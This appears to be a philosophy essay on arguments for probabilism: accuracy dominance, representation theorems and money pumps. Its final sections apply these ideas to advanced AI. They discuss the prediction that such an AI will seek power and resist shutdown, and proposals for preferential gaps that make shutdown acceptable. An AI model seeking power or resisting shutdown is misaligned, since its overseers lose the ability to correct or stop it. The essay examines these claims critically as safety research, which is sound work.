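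Pettigrew has defended Joyce against Hájek, and a footnote in Joyce's paper suggests a good answer. If a score depends only on the credences and the truth values, Joyce's argument needs only that some propositions could have chances that match the credences. Suppose Ada has credences of 0.3 and 0.7 in an ethical claim and its negation. A biased coin could have chances of 0.3 and 0.7, so no other credences can dominate hers when they are about the coin. The arithmetic is the same for the ethical claim, so no other credences dominate hers there either. This also seems to deal with the Moore-paradoxical credences. They may well be irrational, but not because other credences are more accurate in every world. The answer does need an extra condition, since the 2009 theorem allows scores that depend on other things, such as how informative a proposition is.

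A harder objection has the same form as the chance argument. Suppose a mischievous god convinces an agent that certain incoherent credences are the only rational response to her evidence. If she should adopt whatever credences she is certain are uniquely rational, the same reasoning shows that no legitimate score can let other credences dominate these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the natural answer is to restrict this principle to coherent credences, but that nothing justifies the restriction until someone has established probabilism. Joyce might do better to reject the principle, because being certain that some credences are rational doesn't make it rational to adopt them. The Principal Principle is easier to accept, since we don't need a general theory of rationality to see that someone who knows only that a coin is fair should have credence 0.5 in heads.

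### From toadstools to strict propriety

Most current versions of the accuracy argument assume strict propriety. Joyce argues that an agent who expects other credences to be more accurate than her own has a reason not to rely on her own. Suppose an agent has credence 5/6, for each face of a fair die, that it won't come up. On the absolute-value score, she expects to be more accurate if she is certain, for each face, that it won't come up, even though one of them must. But Joyce's argument supports strict propriety only for credences that could be rational. To extend it to all coherent credences, he again appeals to known chances, so Hájek's objections apply here too.

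Robert Williams and Pettigrew avoided chances in 2023 by returning to calibration in a more modest role. They started from Ramsey's remark that if someone must always think the same way about yellow toadstools, his best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are. They require a legitimate score to pass a corresponding test. Among credence functions that give every proposition the same credence, the most accurate must be the one that matches the proportion of truths. If two of three propositions are true, the best uniform credence is 2/3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the continuous and additive scores that pass this test are exactly the continuous and additive scores that are strictly proper. (An additive score is a sum of separate scores for the individual credences.)

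This test is a better starting point than Coherent Admissibility because it does not favour coherent credences. Of the three propositions "it will rain", "it won't rain" and "it will either rain or not", two are true whatever the weather. The best uniform credence is therefore 2/3, even though giving all three that credence is incoherent. The absolute-value score fails the test, because a uniform credence of x in three propositions, two of them true, scores 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x, which is lowest at x = 1. Maher would have to say that if two thirds of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the most accurate single attitude is certainty that each one is. Someone could accept that, but the convenience of using plain distances is a weak reason to do so.

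Given strict propriety, additivity is no longer necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen, in separate work from 2022, with a theorem that needs only continuity and strict propriety. Under those assumptions, each incoherent credence function is strongly dominated by some coherent one, and nothing even weakly dominates a coherent one. The proof, sketched in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, generalizes the picture of Ruth and the nearest point on the line by replacing ordinary distance with the accuracy that a coherent agent would expect to lose by switching to the other credences.

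Ben Levinstein doubts that a good measure of epistemic value must be strictly proper. If a woman meets someone and falls in love, her credences about that person's welfare become very important, but in worlds where they never meet, those credences hardly matter. Additive scores can give some propositions more weight than others, but they can't make the weights depend on which world is actual. Levinstein showed that if the weights can vary in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails. One could reply that his example concerns how much accuracy matters, not how accurate the woman is, but this is less convincing from anyone who already weights propositions by importance.

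Aaron Bronfman, Franz Huber and Hájek each noticed another difficulty, which arises if several scores are equally legitimate. Different scores may recommend different coherent alternatives to Ruth, and perhaps none of these is better than her own credences on every score. Joyce compares this to two theories of well-being that agree that a Bostonian would be better off in Australia. One recommends Sydney and ranks Coober Pedy below Boston, while the other recommends Coober Pedy and ranks Sydney below Boston, so it doesn't follow that she should move to Australia. Joyce answers that only one score is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which. For contexts where only accuracy matters, he favours the Brier score, partly because it combines calibration with a measure of how well credences separate truths from falsehoods.

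Even if accuracy is measured by the Brier score, Ruth's evidence may rule out all the coherent credences that dominate hers. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 0.2 and has no other relevant evidence. By the principle that Joyce himself uses, she should keep her credence of 0.2 in rain and raise her credence in no rain to 0.8. But every coherent pair of credences that dominates hers includes a credence in rain between about 0.248 and 0.255. If it rains, moving to 0.2 and 0.8 would worsen her score from 1.13 to 1.28, so the change she ought to make is not certain to make her more accurate.

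## What do representation theorems and coherence arguments show about a rational agent?

The representation theorem argument starts from an agent's preferences rather than from her bets or her accuracy. The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known list in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
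- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X with some chance, and Z otherwise, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefers Y when it is low enough.

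Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, so their theorem cannot support probabilism. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from a related set of axioms. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, then there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that she prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function p is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

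Patrick Maher's argument in *Betting on Theories* (1993) goes from such a theorem to probabilism in four steps:

1. Rationality requires preferences that satisfy the axioms.
2. By the theorem, anyone with such preferences prefers whatever maximizes expected utility for some p and u.
3. If p and u fit a person's preferences perfectly in this way, they are her credences and utilities.
4. So a rational person's credences are probabilities.

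Maher defends step 3 by treating credences and utilities as a way of interpreting preferences. On his view, an interpretation is correct if it makes good sense of the preferences and better sense than competing interpretations.

### Acting as if

Hájek parodied step 3 with a theory he called Voodooism. It says that rival spirits live inside each person, and that she prefers X to Y when more of her spirits favour X. Transitivity then becomes a claim about numbers of spirits, and the other axioms can be translated similarly. One can "prove" that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if rival spirits lived inside her, but it doesn't follow that they do.

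Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the same point with a bank machine, which we can describe as a human teller who never tires. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps his own preferences. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same p and u as before, although they no longer describe his mind. Someone who shares Maher's view could deny that Holmes could be in this state, but that would repeat step 3.

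Meacham and Weisberg argue that step 3 is either unsupported or trivial. If it is an empirical claim, there is no evidence for it, because psychologists have found that people reliably violate the axioms, and nobody has studied the minds of agents who satisfy them. If it is a definition, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms automatically has probabilistic credences, and anyone else has no credences at all. Probabilism would then never require anyone to change their credences.

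Step 3 can fail even for an agent who maximizes expected utility with coherent credences. Savage's theorem assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Suppose a farmer has credence 1/2 in a drought, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a drought. When she bets small sums, a dollar in a drought has a weight of 1/2 × 2 = 1 and a dollar otherwise has a weight of 1/2. She therefore bets like someone who has credence 2/3 in a drought and values a dollar the same whether or not there is one.

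The weaker conclusion that a rational agent acts as if she had probabilities only redescribes the preferences that step 1 already requires. It also permits odd behaviour. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still acts as if he were maximizing expected utility, as long as some puritan who really was maximizing it would have the same preferences.

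### A rival representation

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda showed that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit credences that are not probabilities, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. His example measured belief on a scale from 1 to 10, but square roots make the point more clearly.

Suppose Mina has credence 0.6 that it will rain, 0.8 that it won't and 1 that it will either rain or not. Her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.4, so they are incoherent. When she makes a decision, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by the square of her credence in it. A picnic is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a museum is worth 6 in any weather. She evaluates them as follows:

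picnic: 0.8² × 10 + 0.6² × 0 = 6.4

museum: 0.8² × 6 + 0.6² × 6 = 6

Mina chooses the picnic. An expected utility maximizer with credences of 0.36 in rain and 0.64 in no rain would get the same numbers. The same holds for every choice if each of Mina's credences is the square root of a probability, because squaring gives the probability back. If she had used her credences as weights without squaring them, the picnic would have scored 8 and the museum 8.4, and she would have chosen the museum. To match the expected utility maximizer, she therefore has to change the decision rule along with the credences.

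Mina is also safe from Dutch books. She would pay $0.36 for a $1 bet on rain and $0.64 for a $1 bet on no rain, and these prices add up to $1. The Dutch book theorem doesn't apply to her, because her fair prices differ from her credences.

Hájek uses Zynda's result as the mirror image of the representation theorem. If a description were true whenever it fit someone's preferences perfectly, Mina's credences would both be probabilities and not be probabilities. Maher could say that expected utility is the better interpretation because it is simpler. Simplicity may be a good reason for an observer to describe Mina that way, but it is harder to see why it would be a reason for Mina to have different credences.

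Hartry Field and Joyce replied that the two descriptions are notational variants, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Hájek was not persuaded, and the reply seems to concede too much, because if 0.6 and 0.36 are two ways of writing the same attitude, then "credences must be probabilities" is only a convention about numbers. But if they are different attitudes, Mina's preferences don't determine which one she has.

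Zynda accepted something like the first option. On his view, as Meacham and Weisberg describe it, only comparisons are real, such as Mina's being more confident of no rain than of rain. Rational agents must then satisfy de Finetti's qualitative axioms. For example, if an agent is more confident that a die will land on one or two than that it will land on three, she must also be more confident of "one, two or six" than of "three or six". Mina's credences satisfy these axioms, since taking square roots doesn't change the order.

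Meacham and Weisberg object that, on this view, there would be no fact about whether someone thinks A *much* more likely than B, or whether one person is more confident of A than another. Any formula that keeps the probabilities in the same order fits the same comparisons, including 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a probability of 0 into −1, 0.5 into 0, and 0.9 into 8. Yet most people would need no time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, and they might need a little longer if the choice were between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

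A defender of notational variants could keep the magnitudes by identifying credence with a possibility's weight in decisions. Rain has a weight of 0.36 on both descriptions of Mina. But this defines credence by its role in choice, and beliefs have other roles, such as causing fear or surprise. Hájek and Lina Eriksson imagine a Buddhist monk who is indifferent between all things and so has no preferences to interpret. He still seems able to have some degree of confidence that the mountain across the valley is Everest.

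In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen (2001) tried to replace step 3 with the norm that someone who is more confident in B than in A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. He then argued that only probabilities fit rational preferences under this norm. Mina is a counterexample, because her credences are not probabilities but still fit her preferences. She is more confident of no rain than of rain, and she would rather have the prize depend on no rain. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the theorem implies only that exactly one *probability function* fits the preferences, which does not rule out a fit with credences that aren't probabilities.

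In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) suggests starting from the probabilities that Joyce's accuracy argument supports and using them to work out what an agent should prefer. This avoids inferring credences from preferences, but probabilism then depends on the accuracy argument.

### Round trips

Step 1 also needs a defence, since it is not obvious that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms. A common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent where she started but with less money. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will "waste a lot of money on taxi rides".

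Like the Dutch book, this has a mirror image, in which the agent gains money. Suppose the traveller would pay exactly $5 for each move she likes and accept exactly $5 to make the reverse move. If she goes from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Oakland and back to San Jose, she pays $15. If she goes the other way round, she receives $15. The two totals would still be equal if each move were worth some other sum to her.

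A second traveller, whose preferences are not cyclic, values being in San Francisco $5 more than being in San Jose, and being in Oakland $5 more than being in San Francisco. At her exact prices, she pays $5 twice on the way to Oakland and accepts $10 to return to San Jose, so she breaks even. The table shows what each traveller gains or loses, first at exact prices and then with every price $1 better for the traveller.

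| Traveller and prices | San Francisco first | Oakland first |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, exact prices | −$15 | +$15 |
| Not cyclic, exact prices | $0 | $0 |
| Cyclic, $1 better | −$12 | +$18 |
| Not cyclic, $1 better | +$3 | +$3 |

At exact prices, the second traveller gives up a chance of gain for safety from loss, just as coherent agents do with fair bets. If the travellers also accept trades at better than their exact prices, both can make a profit, but only the cyclic one can lose money. The second traveller's exact price for each move is the difference in value between the two cities. These differences add up to zero over a round trip, and she never accepts a worse price, so she cannot lose money on the trip.

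Avoiding cycles isn't quite enough for this. If the second traveller would pay $5 for each of the first two moves but would take as little as $8 to return from Oakland, she would lose $2 on the round trip even though her ranking of the cities is transitive. Her prices also have to add up, as Ruth's did for bets. Hájek's paper is about credences, so the taxi example only illustrates how the mirror image carries over to preferences.

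### Must an advanced AI maximize expected utility?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that an artificial intelligence has reason to care about expected utility because an agent whose choices don't fit it will sometimes defeat its own aims. People who use such coherence arguments usually add that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They conclude that such an AI can be described as an expected utility maximizer. Many then predict that it will seek power and resist being shut down.

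Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no one has proved the theorem this argument needs. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

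Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the extra dollar, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such a gap could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, losing a dollar without ever choosing something she liked less than what she had. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that she follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would keep the album. If she knows in advance which trades are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy protects her from every money pump of this kind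 and never requires her to act against a preference.

One commenter replied with a short theorem about an agent that has a price for moving between any two possible worlds and never pays a positive total for a round trip. If such an agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would have to be paid to return to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter had noted, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption.

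Thornley doesn't cite Hájek, but both object to the step from a theorem to a claim about what agents must be like. Hájek grants that everyone who violates the probability axioms is open to a sure loss, and asks what follows from that. Thornley denies the corresponding claim about preferences, because some agents whose preferences violate the relevant axioms can avoid every dominated strategy.

Sami Petersen defended the same conclusion formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), against John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that preferential gaps lead agents into strictly dominated strategies. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using such gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down. Critics worry about "trammelling", in which an agent avoids dominated strategies only by coming to act as if its gaps were filled. A commenter on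 *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's proposal merely moves all the trammelling to the start.

The example of the egg and the album suggests that some of the gap can survive. An agent who has turned down the egg will refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, but one who was never offered the full egg may accept. No fixed ranking of the three prizes explains both of these choices and the original swap. If she were indifferent between the album and the egg minus a dollar, she would prefer the full egg to the album and would never have given up the egg.

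Rationality may require more of agents with gaps in their preferences than avoiding money pumps. Suppose a coin toss determined which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. But the left box gives her the same chances of the egg or the album as the right box, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left box in cases like this. She can do so without ranking the egg against the album, so this requirement doesn't restore completeness.

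### Safety and goals

Coherence arguments do better on the separate question of whether every agent that satisfies the axioms is safe. If one plan is better than another in every possible case, it has a higher expected utility, so an agent that chooses whole plans by expected utility will never choose the worse one. If the plan is only sometimes better and never worse, the same result holds as long as the agent gives a probability above zero to the cases in which it is better. But an expected utility maximizer can still lose money to a liar, a thief or a trader who knows more about the market.

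Probabilism is a norm, so Hájek could ignore how common cheats and benefactors are. Coherence arguments about AI are also predictions, and how common cheats and benefactors are affects which AI systems developers will build and keep. If exploiters are common, there will be pressure to remove cyclic preferences, and the mere possibility of a generous taxi company does little to reduce that pressure. The pressure may be slight if exploiters are rare. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are transitive, and many companies do well anyway.

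Even if an advanced AI satisfies all the axioms, an observer couldn't necessarily work out its goals from this fact. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest. Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't pumped money out of the passenger if the passenger wanted to visit Paris for a while. Omohundro's traveller might similarly enjoy riding around the Bay Area in taxis.

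The description becomes informative if we restrict what the utilities may depend on, for example to the city where the traveller ends up and the money she has left. Her round trip then does count against her. But the restriction is an assumption about what she cares about that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Mina's case is less of a problem for prediction than for probabilism. She and her expected utility counterpart make the same choices, so either description works for predicting them. But an AI's choices fitting an expected utility description isn't enough to infer that it will seek power, because that depends on what its utility function favours. A system that favours being shut down on request is as coherent as one that favours staying switched on.
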